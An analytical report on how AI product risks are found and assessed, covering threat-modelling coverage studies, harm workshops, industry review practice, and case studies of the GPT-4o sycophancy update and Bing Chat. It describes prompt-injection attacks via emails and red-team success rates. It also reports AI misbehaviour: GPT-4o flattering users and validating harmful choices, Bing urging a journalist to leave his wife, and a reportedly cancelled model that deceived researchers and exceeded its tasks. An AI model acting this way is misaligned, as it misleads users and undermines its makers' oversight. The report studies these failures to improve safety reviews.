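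Even those comparisons depend on the tree's questionable rule that the injection is complicated if at least half of the ways in are complicated. In one example, there are two easy ways in and the defender makes one of them harder. The score for the injection then falls, although an attacker could still use the other.

The mail assistant would also get different results, because an attacker who sends a hostile email needs none of the five ways in. Stronger logins would leave the email's score at 3.89. Guardrails would lower it to 2.22, and adding a requirement for the user's approval would lower it to 1.62. But CVSS records only whether the user has to do something, so the score would be the same whether people read each draft carefully or approved it without looking.

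## How much the two methods find

A team can rank only the risks it has found. To judge a method of finding them, researchers often measure its coverage, which is the share of a given list of threats or harms that people find when they use the method:

coverage = listed items found ÷ listed items that apply to the product

Suppose a list has ten types of threat and nine of them could affect the mail assistant. If the team's threat model includes six of the nine, its coverage is 67%. This measure is crude because one example is usually enough to get credit for a whole type. A team that thought only of hidden instructions in messages would score the same for prompt injection as a team that also thought of those in shared documents.

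### Three lists of what can go wrong

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranking of security risks in products built on language models. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August. The risks, in the order given by SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, are:

1. prompt injection;
2. sensitive information disclosure;
3. excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools or permissions than it needs;
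4. supply chain risks, from models, data and software made by others;
5. data and model poisoning, or tampering with what a model learns from;
6. unbounded consumption, when requests use up computing power or run up a huge bill;
7. misinformation;
8. hidden context exposure, such as a leak of the maker's standing instructions;
9. vector and embedding weaknesses, which are flaws in the numerical indexes many products use to search documents;
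10. improper output handling, which means passing a model's output to other software without checking it.

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit, updates it online instead of publishing yearly editions.

NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, lists twelve risks that extend well beyond security. Four concern harmful or false output: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; violent or hateful content; obscene or abusive content; and confabulation, NIST's word for confident false statements. The others are data privacy, environmental impacts, harmful bias, information integrity, information security, intellectual property, components from other companies, and "human-AI configuration", which includes relying too much on a system.

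The choice of list matters a great deal. Here is a rough match between the lists and four failures of the mail assistant:

| Failure | OWASP | ATLAS | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's message contains hidden instructions | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Information security |
| A summary gives the wrong day for a meeting | Misinformation | None | Confabulation |
| The salary letter goes to the wrong Maria | Sensitive information disclosure | None | Data privacy |
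| Summaries are worse in Portuguese | None | None | Harmful bias |

A threat model that covers all of ATLAS could therefore miss three of these four failures. Measuring coverage of a list does not reveal what the list omits, including anything its authors had not yet thought of. For example, OWASP's 2025 edition had no category for hidden context exposure, only a narrower one for leaks of the system prompt.

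A list also reflects what its authors think matters. Earlier editions of OWASP's list relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, the project's leaders also collected records of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to sort, according to the security company ReversingLabs. The practitioners' vote still counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*.

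Prompt injection would have dropped out of OWASP's top ten if the ranking had used incident records alone. According to CyberSaint, OWASP's explanation is that years of work on defences have kept successful attacks down. That may be right, but some attacks, such as ShadowLeak, also leave little trace to report. Misinformation, by contrast, is only seventh on the list, although OWASP noted that it is one of the top threats by number of incidents, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. High coverage of OWASP's list therefore mostly shows that a team agrees with other practitioners.

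### Three threat-modelling methods and one mail system

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage on a system that resembles the mail assistant. The system belongs to a small or medium-sized company, reads customers' emails and PDF attachments, and writes a market report for each customer. Its diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties.

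The researchers searched the literature in June 2025 and narrowed 337 papers down to eight. From these they chose three methods designed for generative AI:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework sorts a system's assets into groups, such as data and models, and lists STRIDE threats for each group.
- ADMIn starts from known attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI is a software tool that adds AI assets, such as prompts, to the diagram and suggests threats from ATLAS and another OWASP resource.

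They applied each method to the four processes that involve AI and to the data flowing in and out of them. They then compared the results with OWASP's 2025 list. Nine of its ten categories applied to the system:

| OWASP category, 2025 | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | | | |
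| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Improper output handling | | | |
| Excessive agency | | | |
| System prompt leakage | | | |
| Misinformation | | | |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |
| **Coverage** | **3 of 9** | **4 of 9** | **4 of 9** |

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI led to the same four categories, and the AI-as-a-Service framework led to three of those, so using all three methods would not have added any. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues still judged that ThreatFinderAI gave the broadest support, which they attributed to its software and its special notation for drawing AI components.

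The researchers did not find prompt injection with the STRIDE-based method, even though the system reads mail from outside the company. A team that relied on that method could miss the mail assistant's best-known threat. None of the methods revealed excessive agency or supply chain risks, which are now third and fourth on OWASP's list. A team that used only these methods might never ask whether the mail assistant needs permission to write to any address, or what happens if the rented model has a flaw.

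The true coverage may be somewhat higher. The researchers gave credit only when a threat clearly matched a category, and they left out the parts of the system without AI. They also tested only one system, and a different product might have suited the methods better. They did not have anyone list threats without a method, so the results do not show whether 44% is better than a team would manage on its own.

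Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated each method on seven points, such as whether it had identified important threats. ThreatFinderAI got the highest average on every point. All three methods got their lowest marks for threats that involve how people use the system, which fits the empty rows in the table. One developer said of leaks through cloud services that "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". The team wanted templates, short training sessions and a link to the software it uses to track tasks. The developers had only read about the methods, so their ratings are first impressions and weak evidence of how much work the methods take.

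### Missed threats and false alarms

Coverage also does not measure false alarms. Suppose experts agree on 50 real threats to the mail assistant, and a team lists 30 threats, including 24 of those 50. The team's coverage is 48%, and the 26 threats it missed are false negatives. If the experts' list is complete, the other six threats the team listed are false alarms, or false positives.

In 2015, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured both kinds of error, and the number of valid threats found per hour, among 57 final-year master's students in computer science who used STRIDE (*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*). Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues summarise the results as showing that STRIDE took a relatively long time and that people using it were prone to overlook threats.

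The students were less experienced than a professional security team, and the study is much older than today's generative AI products. Still, both studies suggest that missed threats are a serious weakness of threat modelling. Before a release, missing a threat is usually worse than raising a false alarm, because a false alarm takes up an afternoon, while the team won't defend against or test for a threat it missed.

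Later research by Mbaka and colleagues, which Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe, suggests that written descriptions of the system and its threats are sometimes more useful than the data flow diagram for noticing what a team has missed. The mail assistant's team could therefore give an outside reviewer a plain written account of what happens to a message, as well as the diagram.

Many new methods have had much weaker tests. For example, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) adapted STRIDE to AI in *STRIDE-AI* and tried their version on one chatbot, which answered questions about a fictional company and read customers' emails. They identified hidden instructions in those emails as a likely threat and ran 50 attack prompts three times each. After they added defences, the share of successful attacks fell from 80% to 15%.

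The defences worked against those 50 prompts. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz did not compare STRIDE-AI with another method, so their result doesn't show whether it finds more threats than ordinary STRIDE or an hour of brainstorming. One of the defences put markers around outside text, and similar marking did little against adaptive attacks in the spotlighting tests described earlier.

### Workshops on two AI products

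Impact assessments have no standard list of right answers, so researchers have mostly asked people to judge the quality of what a team writes. Govers and colleagues did this with 54 participants in ten workshops. Each team brainstormed the benefits and risks of a product, then mitigations for the risks. Some teams used an AI tool, based on GPT-4.1, that offered hints when asked, grouped similar ideas and looked up real incidents.

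Six workshops dealt with a companion chatbot. Teams used empathy mapping, the futures wheel or a blank page, each with and without AI help. The structured methods did clearly better than the blank page, so the researchers dropped it for the other four workshops, which dealt with a system for monitoring patients and allocating donated kidneys. Each combination of product, method and AI help had only one workshop, so one unusually good or bad team could have affected the results.

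The teams produced these numbers of ideas:

| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |

For the chatbot, teams with AI help listed 48% more ideas overall, but only 20% more risks. Most of the extra ideas were benefits and mitigations. For kidney allocation, they listed four more risks, an increase of 10%.

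Five raters scored each idea for plausibility, probability, uniqueness, novelty and ease of use. They also scored benefits for size, risks for severity and mitigations for effectiveness. Chatbot risks identified with AI help scored higher for plausibility (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and severity (3.56 against 3.30), but were no more original. For kidney allocation, the risks identified with AI help were more specific to the product and the mitigations seemed more effective, but most other scores hardly changed.

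Govers and colleagues think AI amplifies the expertise its users already have. Most people know enough about chatbots to reject a weak suggestion or build on a good one, but few know how hospitals allocate kidneys. The choice of raters may also have affected the results, since they used AI often and worked in law or AI engineering, and may not have recognised a really good idea about transplants. Most people are familiar with office mail, so the mail assistant's team would probably get results closer to those for the chatbot.

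The researchers also noticed that the risks people came up with themselves tended to be broader and more long-term, while the AI tool's were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do. A team that relied heavily on the tool might write a lot about wrong summaries but overlook consequences such as a job applicant never hearing back.

After the chatbot workshops, participants who had used AI were less anxious, more confident about assessing risks and more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend. Lower anxiety may help a team get through an assessment, but it doesn't show that the team found the important risks. Raters judged which ideas looked better, but nobody compared the lists with harms that companion chatbots have caused, so the share of real harms the teams found is unknown.

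### People who think the review doesn't apply to them

The workshop participants had volunteered to think about harm. In a company, an assessment often falls to someone who would rather be doing something else. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, spent about 22 hours in meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce such reviews. (RAI stands for "responsible AI", the industry's usual name for this work.)

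The organisation had templates, training and a governance team that coached people through the process. Most data scientists still did as little as they could. One filled in the parts of a template about data sources, which helped with her immediate task, and skipped the parts on fairness and validation. One team completed its forms afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, another data scientist immediately said the project had none.

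Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly to blame. People who mostly hear about bias by race and gender may conclude that a product is harmless if it doesn't deal with either. Someone building the mail assistant could easily reason this way and never consider the salary letter.

The researchers then tested whether stories could change people's minds. They recruited 29 practitioners, most of whom did not already champion this work, and advertised the study as one about evaluating machine learning in general so that it would not attract only enthusiasts. Each participant looked for harms in their own project, using two fairness goals from Microsoft's 2022 impact assessment form. Everyone did the first task without help. For the second, some read ordinary AI-written stories about harm their project could cause, and others read stories designed to be concrete, severe and surprising.

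One of the surprising stories is about David, the only employee who uses a building's accessible lift. Maintenance software learns that the lift gets little use and keeps postponing its repairs, until it breaks down and traps him for hours. The average results were:

| Stories in the second task | Minutes spent, first and second task | Harms listed, first and second task | New categories of harm in the second task |
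|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5, then 8.3 | 1.46, then 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Surprising | 5.4, then 16.6 | 1.31, then 2.31 | 1.38 |

One participant, who worked on code generation, listed no harms at first, saying that "in my area of research, the societal harms are very low." After reading the stories, he accepted that his system might work less well on code written by people who don't use English. By contrast, a participant who had read the ordinary stories asked whether he could just copy and paste one of them into the form.

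The difference between the groups is large for such a small study, and suggests that the same form can produce very different assessments depending on who fills it in and what they have just read. But even with the better stories, people listed only about two harms each. The researchers didn't check whether those harms were likely, and they looked only at fairness. A dramatic story could also distract people from dull, common failures, such as getting the day of a meeting wrong. Only nine people answered a follow-up survey after two months, too few to show whether the effect lasted.

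### Time, staff and training

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how people in companies do this work. Some practices have improved. Before 2022, checks for unfair results often depended on one motivated employee. More recent studies describe regular procedures and specialist jobs, and good documentation now counts towards some employees' performance targets.

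The pressures on reviewers have changed less. In more than 120 of the studies, companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than building and releasing products. Reviewers often had to work to the product team's schedule, which left time only for a superficial check. Teams were understaffed, and people who took on work outside their own jobs burned out. Start-ups had even less time and money for reviews than large companies.

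More than 120 studies also found that the people doing the work lacked knowledge or training. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used a selection of them to argue that their model was fair. A form completed by people without the right knowledge can look thorough but miss many risks.

Products built from several companies' parts, such as the mail assistant, are even harder to assess because no company sees the whole product. Deng and colleagues expect this problem to grow.

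The review also shows how little anyone knows about whether these assessments work. Deng and colleagues counted 106 studies that used interviews, 28 that used surveys and only two that ran controlled experiments. Interviews are good for learning that reviewers feel rushed, but they can't show how many harms those reviewers miss as a result. To measure that, researchers could give similar teams the same product and different amounts of time, then compare the harms each team finds.

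Most of the studies also concern older kinds of AI, such as software that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. Their findings may not apply to the mail assistant, because it could write almost anything, whereas a reviewer can list the possible outputs of the loan software. Only nine studies included participants from Asia. The search ended in August 2025, too early to include the workshops by Govers and colleagues. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's forms and methods feature in much of this literature.

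### Automating the reviews

Software could do some of the work of reviewers who are short of time. In May 2025, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the privacy and other risks of product changes. According to internal documents, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of risks and requirements. Critics, including former employees, feared that harmful changes would get through more easily. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for novel and complex issues. That October, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation because automation had reduced the need for some roles.

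Meta's answer is reasonable if the company can reliably tell which changes are low-risk. Someone has to make that judgement before the full review, often based on what the product team writes. The data scientist who saw no concerns in his project would probably have described it as low-risk, and the GovGPT team answered "No" to every question about sensitive uses. Suppose a company automates 900 of its 1,000 reviews a year, and one in 50 of those changes is riskier than its questionnaire suggests. Eighteen such changes would then go out each year without human review. A company could estimate the real number by having people review a random sample of the automated decisions.

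*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) tested a less drastic arrangement, in which AI agents helped people look for failures in shopping assistants. The study involved testing a working product rather than doing an impact assessment, but it required similar decisions about what to look for and what counts as harm. Each of 71 auditors worked both with and without the agents. One agent suggested attacks, another flagged possible failures in the answers, and a third drafted the report.

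With this help, the average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual auditors tried a wider range of attacks. But the suggestions sometimes narrowed what people tried next, and auditors often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. Similarly, a participant in the workshops by Govers and colleagues said that team members became "less critical of what the tool said" when they were short of time. According to Deng and colleagues, many reviewers are normally short of time.

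AI seems more useful for giving reviewers something to think about than for making their decisions. The surprising stories in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, which were also written by AI, led people to spend longer on the task, whereas a finished report gives a busy reviewer a reason to stop. The mail assistant's team could write its own list of harms first, ask an AI tool for people and uses it had missed, and record why it rejected any suggestions. A named person would still decide what risk to accept.

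Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners about what they would need before acting on an AI-assisted audit. The practitioners wanted to know which parts of the product the audit had covered, and to be able to repeat a successful attack after a fix. They also pointed out that someone would have to test and maintain the auditing agents. An agent that never flagged harm to people outside the company, for example, would leave the same gap in every assessment it helped to write.

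## What makes a failure mode novel

When a product fails in a way its review missed, the maker often calls the failure unforeseen. That can mean that nobody had thought of it, which is a limit on what reviews can do, or that many people had and the reviewers could have tested for it but did not.

A failure mode is novel if the review for a particular release had no entry, test or owner for it, even if someone elsewhere knew of it. For example, if the mail assistant's makers had used only the STRIDE-based method in the study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, prompt injection could have been novel to them, although security researchers had known about such attacks for years.

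### Five situations

People use "unforeseen" for at least five situations, and each calls for a different improvement to the review:

| Before the release | Example from the mail assistant | What the review needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had imagined the failure | No example is possible, since whoever gave one would have imagined it | A way to notice strange behaviour early and withdraw the product |
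| Researchers knew of it, but the review had no test for it | The assistant tells users that their angry replies are fair, and the maker never ran a published test for flattery | Someone who turns new research and incident reports into tests |
| The review listed it but rated it low | The team called a mix-up between two Marias rare and forgot that the assistant sends 10 million replies a day | Better estimates, and a date for checking them against real use |
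| Someone noticed it, but a manager overruled them | A tester complains that drafts promise too much, but users in a trial like them | A rule about whose doubts can delay a release, and a written reason for overriding them |
| It arose from changes that were each harmless alone, or from a new use | One update saves summaries for later and another lets the assistant answer colleagues without approval, so a stranger's hidden instructions can trigger a reply days afterwards | Tests of the finished combination, and a new review when people start using the product differently |

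A risk that the team listed but rated low isn't strictly novel. One failure can fit several rows. EchoLeak belongs partly in the last row, because it combined small exceptions in several defences.

The remedies don't substitute for one another. If a manager overruled a tester, another automated test might catch that failure next time, but the manager could still overrule the next tester. If nobody had imagined the failure, a rule about testers' doubts might not have helped, because the testers may not have had any.

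### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, as OpenAI noted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

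A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update was made and checked. To produce an update, OpenAI tests many small changes to the training separately, combines them and evaluates the result. During training, the model first learns from a broad set of ideal answers. It then writes its own answers, which OpenAI scores using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, is safe and appeals to users. The model becomes more likely to write high-scoring answers, so its behaviour depends on how much weight OpenAI gives each signal.

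OpenAI wanted its April update to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users' feedback can also favour answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

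Changes that are harmless separately can cause a failure when combined. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, while users' feedback scores the flattering one 3 points higher. If the main signal counts for 80% and feedback for 20%, the honest answer wins by 1 point. Now suppose three separate changes each shift ten percentage points from the main signal to feedback. Any one of them leaves the honest answer ahead by half a point, so a team that tested each change separately would see no problem, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by half a point.

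OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, using four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covers | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it comes across | Some testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
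| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem that OpenAI mentions |
| A/B tests | A small number of users try the new version, and OpenAI compares their ratings and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, already discouraged it. Staff were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users, whereas a sycophantic model can harm people who have no bad intentions.

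The A/B test was especially misleading because it measured success by users' approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to win. Adding more users would probably have produced the same result with greater confidence.

The numbers were good, but a few testers were uneasy. OpenAI launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call". Willison (2025) considers it the biggest mistake in the episode.

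The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday the model's behaviour was clearly a problem. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The update, known internally as HH, had won the A/B tests partly because people were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

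The rollback restored a version from late March that was also too flattering, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged. OpenAI's release process had therefore let a sycophantic model through at least once before HH. The late-March version was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

The case fits several of the five situations. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, so the failure was known but untested. Testers noticed something, but the people who approved the launch overruled them. The behaviour seems to have come from a combination of changes. It also did more damage because people had begun using ChatGPT in a new way, for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen less of a year earlier.

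The update may also fit the third situation, a listed risk with a low rating. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but it hasn't published any rating. The update does not fit the first situation, because OpenAI had named the failure in its own rules before the launch.

### What OpenAI did about its promises

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy and explain the known limitations of each update. In some cases, it would let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch.

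OpenAI did add the tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and its replacement 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI gives only these relative falls, not the underlying rates. If the mail assistant flattered its users in 4% of 200 million daily answers, a 75% cut would still leave 2 million flattering answers a day.

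OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. This directly addresses the cause of the failure, but a model can learn to earn the reward without becoming equally honest in cases where the scoring is unreliable. OpenAI also did the scoring itself. Georgetown Law complained in July 2025, before GPT-5 came out, that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone else to verify them.

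The new tests did not at first cover two closely related failures, emotional dependency and mental distress. OpenAI wrote in the same system card that it was researching both, and that they were important but hard to measure and seemed to be uncommon. It added them to its standard tests for future models that October, as it announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*.

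The results in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* suggest that the August release needed those tests. On a set of difficult conversations about mental health, the August version of ChatGPT's default model followed OpenAI's rules 27% of the time, and the October version did so 93% of the time. For emotional reliance, the figures were 51% and 98%. GPT-5 had therefore launched three months after the promised reforms with a serious weakness that OpenAI knew about in general terms but did not yet cover in its standard tests.

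The word "uncommon" also gave little idea of how many people were affected. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 560,000 people out of 800 million weekly users. This doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, but how it answered these users mattered. By November 2025, both subjects were part of OpenAI's safety review before release, according to its *GPT-5.1 System Card*.

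The promise to block launches is harder to check because companies rarely announce products they decided not to release. The best evidence came in September 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model did not follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. If the report is right, OpenAI has cancelled at least one major release because of how the model behaved.

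Still, cancelling a model that deceives its makers is easier to justify than cancelling a popular one whose behaviour seems slightly wrong. The pressure to please users continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. It is also unclear whether the alpha phase took place.

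### Bing Chat in February 2023

Microsoft had faced a similar problem two years earlier. In February 2023 it gave a limited group of users access to a new version of its search engine, Bing, which included a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. During a two-hour conversation, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife (Mollman, 2023, *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*).

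According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), red teaming of GPT-4 without any added safeguards began in late summer 2022. A team from several disciplines then attacked the Bing chatbot over many rounds, and other testers used it without trying to break it. Before the launch, Microsoft also developed measures of jailbreaks, harmful content and answers that the search results did not support.

To measure harmful content, experts wrote templates, a simulated user held conversations based on them, and GPT-4 labelled the results. Hanna Wallach, who led this research, explains in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers with Hanna Wallach* that a completed template could ask for help persuading a sister that dating an Arab man is sinful. Her team had spent the previous eight months working on how to measure unfair treatment and stereotypes, and it expanded that framework for Bing. This kind of test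 is good at finding bigotry but less likely to find behaviour such as a chatbot declaring its love for a married journalist.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, reported that 71% of users had given the AI-written answers a thumbs-up. But in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft thought that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The company also found people using the chatbot for "social entertainment", a use it "didn't fully envision".

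Microsoft soon limited conversations to five turns, each a question and a reply, and allowed no more than 50 turns a day. In another post, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, it said that most people found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If Microsoft counted replies as messages, 50 messages is about 25 questions. Problems could start at 15 questions, so more than 1% of conversations may have been long enough to go wrong.

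Days later, after users asked for longer chats, Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. In the post announcing the change, *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft said that internal testing would not typically find long, intricate sessions.

However, some people had already seen the same behaviour. On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had told her "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). Sydney was an earlier version of the Bing chatbot, and Microsoft had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge, first said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*).

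It is hard to tell how much Microsoft knew. Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reports that the company had spent months trying to fix aggressive replies, which is hard to reconcile with Parakhin's first statement unless the complaints never reached him. That June, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft to slow down because an inadequately trained model could give strange answers. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* summarises the story.

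Bing Chat best fits the second and fifth situations. Users had reported hostile replies, but none of the measures Microsoft describes was designed to track the chatbot's tone over a long session. Social entertainment was a new use of a search engine. If the Journal's report is accurate, the case also fits the fourth situation, in which a manager overrules someone who notices a problem. Microsoft may have considered long sessions and judged them too rare to matter, but it has not published any pre-launch documents that show this.

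After the problems Bing's chatbot had in long conversations, no chatbot maker could reasonably call such conversations an unknown danger. Yet in 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* still listed stronger safeguards for them as a planned improvement. It was published after a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had talked to ChatGPT for months.

### The argument from imagination

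Executives defended the Bing launch by saying no lab test could have found the problem. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". His colleague Yusuf Mehdi made much the same point in GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023). A year later, in Microsoft's *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly*, Sarah Bird, who was in charge of putting the company's responsible AI work into practice, said that "we don't know how people will use this new technology". OpenAI likewise wrote after the GPT-4o episode that it can't predict every issue.

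The argument behind these remarks has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A review can find only the failures that somebody thinks to look for.
2. People will use a popular product in ways that nobody has thought of, and some of those uses will cause new failures.
3. Therefore some failures will get past every review, and the company can discover them only by releasing the product.

The first premise is true of a fixed test, since somebody has to write it, but reviewers can also explore and recognise bad answers they hadn't predicted. OpenAI's expert testers noticed that GPT-4o felt wrong, though they had no test for it. Wallach says that when Microsoft's researchers first tried GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, they saw novel risks as well as familiar ones.

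Exploratory testing finds failures only in the situations testers try, and Microsoft's testers evidently seldom tried long conversations. This was a choice, because Microsoft already had software that could simulate a user. If one long conversation in a hundred went badly wrong, 300 simulated conversations would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one example. Someone would still have had to read the conversations or tell another model what to look for, but a reader would surely have noticed a search engine professing love to a user, even without having imagined that failure beforehand.

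The second premise is also partly right. Microsoft didn't fully expect people to chat with Bing for fun, and OpenAI had not focused on deeply personal advice. But both uses were imaginable. In 2020, OpenAI's safety and policy researchers were already worried about Replika, an app that used the company's technology to create AI friends. Some users fell in love with these friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", she told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

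A weaker form of the first half of the conclusion still holds. Reviewers have limited time, people are inventive, and some failures will get through even a very good review. This is a good reason to plan for surprises, but it doesn't show that any particular failure was a surprise, and neither of these two failures was completely unexpected.

The GPT-4o case counts against the second half of the conclusion, that only release can reveal such failures. Users in the A/B test liked the update, while the people who noticed a problem were inside the company. Exposing a product to the public helps only if the company measures more than whether users like it. Releases also vary widely. Microsoft began with a limited preview, whereas OpenAI gave its update to everyone within two days.

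Two famous cases can't show how common the first situation is. Journalists look for early warnings after a scandal and publish what they find, so a famous failure is more likely than an obscure one to have a known warning. A failure that nobody had imagined might also be so strange that people take years to connect it with the product.

### Hindsight and evidence from before the launch

The strongest defence of the companies is that failures look foreseeable only afterwards. Suppose the mail assistant's testers raise 200 doubts before release, and five turn out to be serious. The product's owner cannot tell from the list which five matter, and might never release anything if every doubt caused a delay. After the release, a reporter finds the five accurate warnings and no one remembers the other 195.

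The objection applies strongly to the complaint from India, which was a public forum post about an earlier model. The customer service representative who answered it didn't understand what it was about. The reports of OpenAI's warning to Microsoft also appeared after the failure, when everyone had a reason to remember being cautious.

It works less well for GPT-4o. "Slightly off" is vague, but the testers were experienced, the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and public tests for it existed. OpenAI could probably have run one in a few days. The fair standard is whether checking a doubt was worth the effort, given what people knew at the time. By that standard, the mail assistant's maker could spend half a day on each of its 200 doubts. That is 100 working days, or two weeks for ten testers.

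Evidence written before the launch avoids much of the problem with hindsight. Different records would settle different parts of the question:

| Situation | GPT-4o | Bing Chat | Evidence from before the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had imagined it | No | No | A thorough search of research, complaints and internal messages that finds nothing |
| Known but not tested | Yes | Probably | The list of tests, and the research and complaints that staff had seen |
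| Listed but rated low | Possibly | Possibly | The risk list, with its ratings and the reasons for them |
| Noticed, then overruled | Yes | Possibly | Testers' dated messages and the record of who approved the launch |
| Combined changes or a new use | Both | A new use | Test results for the finished version, and figures on how people used earlier ones |

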